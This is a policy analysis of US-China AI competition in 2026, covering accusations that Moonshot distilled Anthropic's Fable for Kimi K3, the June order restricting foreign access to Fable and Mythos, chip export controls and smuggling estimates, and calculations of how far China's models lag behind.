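Moonshot released a preview of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it came close to Anthropic's Fable 5. Six days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and that the Chinese embassy called the charge "entirely unfounded". Kratsios showed no proof, which researchers criticised, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. The September advisory repeats that Moonshot took "significant" Fable data for K3 but gives no amount. Anthropic's count of 3.4 million exchanges cannot include any with Fable, because Anthropic published the count in February, before Fable existed.

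Moonshot had already denied rumours of distillation the day before Kratsios wrote. 林 (2026), in *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, credited K3's progress to the firm's own architecture. 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*, a Taiwanese report, lists the three methods he named: a new training procedure that he said halves the cost of reaching a given performance, a method for handling very long texts efficiently, and one that improves how information passes between a model's layers. Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian version of a CNN story, reports that Moonshot also denied the American accusations.

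科技日报's *正听* (2026), a column in a Chinese state newspaper, similarly argues that nobody gets good marks by copying homework, and that Moonshot has published a technical report that anyone can check. But a model with an original architecture can still be trained on answers from another company's model, because architecture and training data are separate choices. Moonshot's methods are good evidence that its engineers are capable, though they don't establish where all of its data came from.

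The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports doubts that the 15 days between Fable's release on 1 July and K3's preview were long enough for large-scale distillation. Fable had also been on sale for three days in June. Collecting answers would not have taken long, since 15 days at the rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba would yield 9.6 million exchanges. Training takes longer, and Moonshot must have done most of the work on so large a model before Fable came out. Fable's answers could therefore have influenced only the last stage, in which developers adjust a nearly finished model, though that stage can improve skills such as programming a good deal.

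### How much does distillation explain?

Fedasiuk supports sanctions on companies that get access by fraud, but he thinks many people in Washington overrate how much distillation has helped China. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and calls Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating AI agents homegrown. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, also thinks distillation cannot explain K3's performance. His view carries some weight because he otherwise attacked K3, arguing that free models reduce the profits that pay for research.

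In April the State Department also told its diplomats that copied models look comparable to the original on selected tests but do not match its full performance. If so, distillation helps the Chinese companies' reputation more than their abilities. That is hard to reconcile with American officials' claim that distillation threatens the country's technological lead, unless the copies have improved.

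SCSP used Epoch AI's combined index to compare the best American and Chinese models. By its rough reading of a chart, China was about 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. The gap grew during 2025 even though, according to the agencies, Chinese companies were distilling American models on a large scale throughout the year. It might have grown more without distillation. SCSP accepts that test scores cannot be used to separate copying from real engineering gains.

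The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, which puts it between the two positions. If the estimate is right, ending distillation completely would double the American lead, but China would still be only about a year behind because of its own chips and engineers.

### The June directive

In June 2026 the American government tried to control access to a model directly. Anthropic had released two closely related models on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public with restrictions on sensitive subjects such as hacking, while Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*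 (Chow, 2026), this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). A payment card or an internet address may show where a customer is, but not the customer's nationality. Employees of many nationalities may also share one business account. As with electricity in Britain, the government could keep Fable from foreigners only by keeping it from people at home as well.

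The reason for the order is disputed. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says officials acted after Amazon's chief executive told them that one of his researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards that might help hackers. Anthropic replied that models already on sale had the same weakness, and at least one security researcher who saw the work described it as defensive. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

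The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

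Mayer Brown's lawyers see several problems with this. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. The department had itself said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technical knowledge is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. The rule on military intelligence covers particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled.

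The lawyers do think the government had some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do. The rule that an American professor may need a licence to explain controlled technology to a foreign student is also a precedent of sorts. But the student keeps the knowledge, whereas Anthropic's weights stayed on its own computers and, as Reddie puts it, only access to a capability crossed the border.

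On 26 June the department let listed trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about two and a half weeks offline.

Hoefer distinguishes two principles the government could have followed. The first is to control a model only if it lets an adversary do something the adversary could not do with other tools. The second is to control any model with a dangerous ability. He notes that the first requires officials to know what every other model can do, so they may drift towards the second, which is easier to apply. Under the second they would have to restrict nearly every leading model. The first seems better for denying a technology to a rival, since a control on something the rival can get elsewhere mostly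 hurts the seller. But officials have to apply it before they are certain that a model meets it, because they can't take back an ability once it has spread.

The June order also showed how quickly access to a model can end when it runs only on its owner's computers. Britain could do nothing about the jet engines it had already sold to the Soviet Union, but one letter ended all use of Fable within hours. The government had trouble cutting off only the people it was worried about.

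### Buying through Singapore

Less than two weeks after the order ended, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as linked to China's military, but the listing does not bar them from buying such services. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that the sales were legal because American controls apply to particular companies and places, and Singapore is not restricted. Within a month, the government had barred a Canadian from using one American model, while an Alibaba subsidiary could legally buy others.

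OpenAI blocks direct use from China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in countries where it thinks it can enforce its safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units*. In June it suspended users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and told the government. Google acknowledged that geographical limits alone will not stop sophisticated users. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries.

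Anthropic's stricter rule does not seem to have protected it, since the 28.8 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba came through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI at least knew who some of its Chinese customers were and could cut them off. But a company that sells to Alibaba's subsidiary cannot be sure what happens to the answers. Bought access is useful to a rival state but risky to depend on, because the seller can see what its customers ask and can end the service in a crisis, much as Britain cut Germany's telegraph cables in 1914.

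### Giving the weights away

Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models. Antena 3 attributes this partly to their having fewer chips and less capital than American companies. Free models attract users quickly all over the world, and many organisations like to run them on their own machines to keep sensitive data in-house.

A company that has too few chips to serve all its customers gives up less by letting other people run its model. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand was close to the limit of its computers. Few customers have the hardware to run a model as large as K3 themselves, so Moonshot can still charge the rest for access. Huang Zhenxin said Moonshot's largest source of revenue is selling developers access to its models, and that the company intends to keep releasing the weights.

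Open release also hurts competitors that make their money by selling access, which is why Ball objected to it. But it helps other American companies. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said they should "absolutely" use Chinese models when they offer better value. According to Fedasiuk, this has caused a dispute in Washington between people who want to ban Chinese models for security reasons and software developers who already rely on them.

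China's government has also considered limiting open release, with good reason. A Chinese company that publishes its model's weights gives them to the American armed forces as well as to Chinese users, and nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous. While Chinese models trail American ones, open release does China fairly little harm, since the United States already has something better. If a Chinese company took the lead, each free release would give that lead away. China's government stopped Meta from buying Manus to keep a team and its know-how in Chinese hands, and it would have a stronger reason to stop a company from publishing the best model in the world.

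## Can AI chips be kept from a rival?

Anyone who downloads or steals a model needs chips to run it, and far more to train the next one. Chips are the easiest part of AI to withhold, because each can be used by only one party at a time and customs officers can count them. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, in data centres that are hard to hide.

Only a few companies can make chips that are good enough. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI processors at more than 90 percent. In 2020 TSMC, in Taiwan, made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips that factories produce for outside customers. Its supplier ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

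A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on silicon. The smallest detail it can print is roughly

*d* = *k*λ/NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses, and *k* depends on the process and is about 0.3 at best. The older machines use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, so *d* is about 43 nanometres. An EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12. A factory without EUV can get finer detail by printing each layer in several passes, but every pass costs money and may be slightly out of line. China can therefore make fairly advanced chips, but it makes fewer of them and wastes more.

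### Chips and enriched uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment. Both need expensive facilities and an input that is hard to produce and whose quality officials can measure. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making them have only one manufacturer, while each good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. If Kemp is right, nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge. But no country has yet built a commercial EUV machine by itself, and ASML's machines rely on German mirrors and American light sources.

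The comparison fails in several ways, most of which Sastry and colleagues point out themselves. Chips, unlike uranium, don't give off radiation that a detector at a port can pick up. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, but the chips used to train a language model can also be used to forecast the weather or recommend videos. A state with a published bomb design still needs fissile material, whereas anyone with a published model can skip the training, the step that needed most of the chips.

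A state also has to bring uranium home to make a bomb from it, but it can use chips in another country and bring home only the finished model. But chip controls can still be useful when many chips are smuggled, which is not true of controls on plutonium. A few kilograms of smuggled plutonium are enough for a bomb and keep for decades, while a few thousand smuggled chips are a small part of what a leading model needs, and the number needed has been growing about fivefold a year.

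### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates the first broad controls to 7 October 2022. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It has changed the rules many times since.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
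| October 2022 | Licences for the best AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sold China the H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits based on computing power | Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip with fast memory |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Huawei relied partly on stockpiles |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The new administration said in May that it would not enforce it |
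| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Washington relented in July, and in August asked for 15 percent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Beijing limited imports |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | China promised countermeasures |

The first rule applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with one another, so Nvidia made the H800, which had slower links. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s. Manufacturers can design their next chips to stay within any limit of this kind. The control on memory restricted a component that every AI chip needs, whoever designs it. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, suggests that the bureau wanted to close such loopholes.

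The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled some model weights. Chipmakers and several friendly governments objected. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026.

The largest reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump approved the sale of the H200, which has more than six times the computing power of the H20. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing policy from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United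 States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff on them.

Beijing then held up the sales. In January Chinese officials told companies to buy H200s only when necessary. A source quoted in BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". The officials then approved imports in March, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026). By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The buyers had pulled back after new guidance from Beijing.

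Few H200s can have arrived through official channels by July, when The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story from November, reports that several large internet companies had by then received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Chinese firms had ordered about 2 million H200s for $54 billion, or $27,000 each, so 600,000 would cost some $16 billion. Nvidia reported sales of $2.4 billion for the whole product family in the quarter to October. Either Nvidia had sold most of the stockpile earlier, or it had not yet counted the sales, or Reuters' sources were wrong about the number.

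On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, and did not say why.

### Smuggling

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated the scale of chip smuggling with a probabilistic model based on public evidence, in a paper published by the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2025). They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Single orders could be very large. In one case the paper cites, a smuggler handled servers with 2,400 Nvidia chips worth $120 million, and in another, Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million.

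Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the chips mentioned in smuggling indictments and press investigations, and got the equivalent of nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The H100, a 2022 chip, is used by researchers as a unit of computing power. Allowing for undetected smuggling raised the estimate to a median of 660,000, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The report puts the lower figure at about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a total of about 1.2 million from those two sources. Smuggled chips would then account for 35 percent of all China's AI computing power at the median, and from 19 to 57 percent across the range.

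Trade statistics offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At the $50,000 a chip implied by the smuggler's order, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 64,000 chips, a tenth of the median estimate. If the other nine-tenths exist, they must have come by other routes or been recorded under other descriptions.

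Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", arguing that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, contradicted him, Quartz reported. A single chip is much harder to track than a rack of servers. In 2026, C4ADS, an American research group that works from trade and company records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million as part of larger contracts. In another case, smugglers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand.

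Enforcement has some effect. 80,000 Hours reports that after the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully use Nvidia's best chips as long as the chips stayed outside China. Tencent agreed to rent some from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance ran a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there, then carry it home.

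80,000 Hours calls renting from the cloud the biggest channel for China to get US compute, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much China rents. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, if any providers track the figure, they do not publish it and, as far as its author knows, do not share it with the American government.

The November rule was meant to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless an American company will use them. Data centres that already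 served Chinese customers above the limit got 90 days to obtain a licence.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as about 15,800 units, and the limit allows roughly 760 of them. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, those chips would do 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A company just under the limit could therefore repeat that training in about five months, but it could not come close to training a leading model of 2026.

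The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which video or product a user sees next. Companies such as ByteDance need many chips to run these systems, and the same chips could train a language model at night. Bucy's task force distrusted promises of civilian use for a similar reason.

The bureau may also have lacked the power to make this rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau's own guidance had said providing computing capacity was not an export, and that the bureau had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it this authority. A court could still decide that the bureau acted before it had that authority.

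Chinese companies can also buy large numbers of weaker chips. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the limits, for over $35 billion. Such cards exchange data slowly, which makes them less convenient for training large models, but they can do much of the work of answering users' questions.

### Huawei, SMIC and the EUV prototype

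Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, a partly state-owned company in Shanghai, makes them. In August 2023 Huawei surprised American officials with a phone containing an SMIC chip of a type that TSMC had first mass-produced in 2018. SMIC had made it without EUV, by printing layers in several passes. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that another Huawei phone contained a chip made with a more advanced SMIC process that also did not use EUV. The process was still well behind TSMC's equivalent, introduced in 2020.

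Quantity has been a bigger problem than design. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the 910C, in 2026. Each 910C uses two silicon dies and on paper has about four-fifths of an H100's computing power. But many of these chips were only partly Chinese. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had unknowingly made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's AI processors, which Huawei had ordered through other companies, before TSMC stopped in 2024.

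Memory became the tighter limit once those stocks ran down. 80,000 Hours says only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

China has made progress on EUV itself. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype machine early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about eighteen years to get from its first prototype to chips on the market. The Chinese team should be faster because it knows the method works and has older ASML parts to study, but making mirrors and light sources this precise requires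 a great deal of tacit knowledge. The former ASML engineers brought some of that knowledge with them, as Slater did for his cotton mill.

### From chips to months

If the compute behind leading models grows fivefold a year, the 16-fold American advantage that 80,000 Hours reports means that China has the compute the leader had *t* years earlier, with 5ᵗ = 16. That gives

*t* = ln 16 / ln 5 = 1.7 years

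or 21 months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, and the latest estimates are close to half a year.

The calculation assumes that each country uses its national total on a single training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the top laboratories use only part of the world's AI chips. If a Chinese company could concentrate four times as large a share of its country's chips on one model as an American company does, the ratio would fall from 16 to 4 and the lag to 10 months. The smaller Chinese companies show little sign of doing this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together.

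The ratio of 16 may also be too high. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China about 11 percent of the world's AI compute, measured by electricity use. The United States cannot have more than the other 89 percent, so the ratio is at most about 8. Measuring by electricity somewhat overstates China's share, because Chinese-made chips do less work per watt. With either number, it remains unclear how to count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

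The larger omission is that training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor *f* each year, and Chinese companies use methods as good as the Americans', the lag in years is ln 16 / ln (5*f*). A common estimate for *f* is about 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that *f* is much higher for followers trying to match an already demonstrated ability, and its author expects a factor of about 20 over the next year.

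| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Lag if the US has 16 times the compute | Lag if the US has 8 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | 16 months |
| 3-fold | 12 months | 9 months |
| 20-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

The middle row is close to the 13 months that researchers expect from compute alone. The bottom row matches the measured gap but does not explain it. MIRI's factor of 20 comes from comparing actual models, some of which had learned from stronger ones, so it already includes the effects of copying and distillation.

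*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers separately the ways a company with few chips can keep up. It argues that such companies probably don't invent better methods faster, since most experiments need a lot of compute. Copying helps them, but the leaders can copy too. The paper suggests that distillation helps most, and its rough estimate is that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in compute severalfold without eliminating it.

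These formulas also give a rough estimate of how much each leak shortens the lag. With an *f* of 3, doubling China's compute shortens it by about three months. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025, and would have had 1.2 million without smuggling. Smuggling therefore shortened the lag by about two months. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have added a third to the 2025 total, which would have shortened the lag by just over one month, and by less by the time they could have arrived.

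### Do the controls speed up Chinese independence?

Huang argued for years that export controls would cost American companies the Chinese market and help their Chinese competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, thought Chinese companies would put less effort into making their own hardware if they depended on American hardware. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials approved the H200 partly for this reason, after seeing Chinese firms step up work on their own chips from 2022. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers hoped to triple output in 2026.

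The state of Chinese chip software partly supports this argument. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software as bug-prone and badly documented. Developers therefore prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. Engineers who have to use Huawei's chips instead find bugs that Huawei can then fix. Britain would have gained in the same way if Germany had stopped selling it magnetos in 1904.

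Huang and Sacks are less convincing about what Beijing would do if it could buy chips freely. When the United States offered the H200, Chinese officials restricted it to protect their own chip industry. According to The Information, they wanted companies to use the American chips for training and Chinese ones for answering users. So Beijing was willing to use American chips for the work Chinese chips did badly, while keeping a market for Huawei. China had made chip independence a national goal by 2015, long before the controls. The controls have probably made that effort larger and more urgent, but selling more chips would not end it.

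There is better evidence that the controls slow China, though some of it has other explanations. By October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 in China, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would not pay that if Chinese chips were nearly as good, but Beijing's own import limits helped push the price up. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, says the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

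80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China each year, and attributes this largely to the controls. If China had to rely entirely on its own production and the ratio of total compute rose to 50, the lag in the middle row of the table would grow from 12 months to 17. TSMC and Nvidia were far ahead of their Chinese rivals before 2022, so the controls did not cause the whole difference. But they have made the gap harder to close, especially by keeping EUV machines out of China since 2019.

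Withholding chips costs the United States less than banning machinery exports cost Britain. British machine-makers lost foreign orders that domestic buyers did not replace. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule would cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Nvidia said its backlog of orders was so large that its total revenue would not change. Its revenue could fall in a year when it has chips left over.

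The case for selling is even weaker for the machines that make chips. A Chinese company that buys an H200 gets one chip that will be out of date in a few years, while one that buys an EUV machine can make its own chips for decades and learn from every batch. Bucy's task force would have called an EUV machine keystone equipment.

Whether the chip controls are worth their side effects depends on when the lead matters most. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes the gap in compute as unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and as uncertain after that. If the Shenzhen machine works by 2030, the controls will have given the United States less than a decade. That may be enough if AI changes the balance of power before then, but if AI takes as long as electricity did, China will have its own chips for most of that time.
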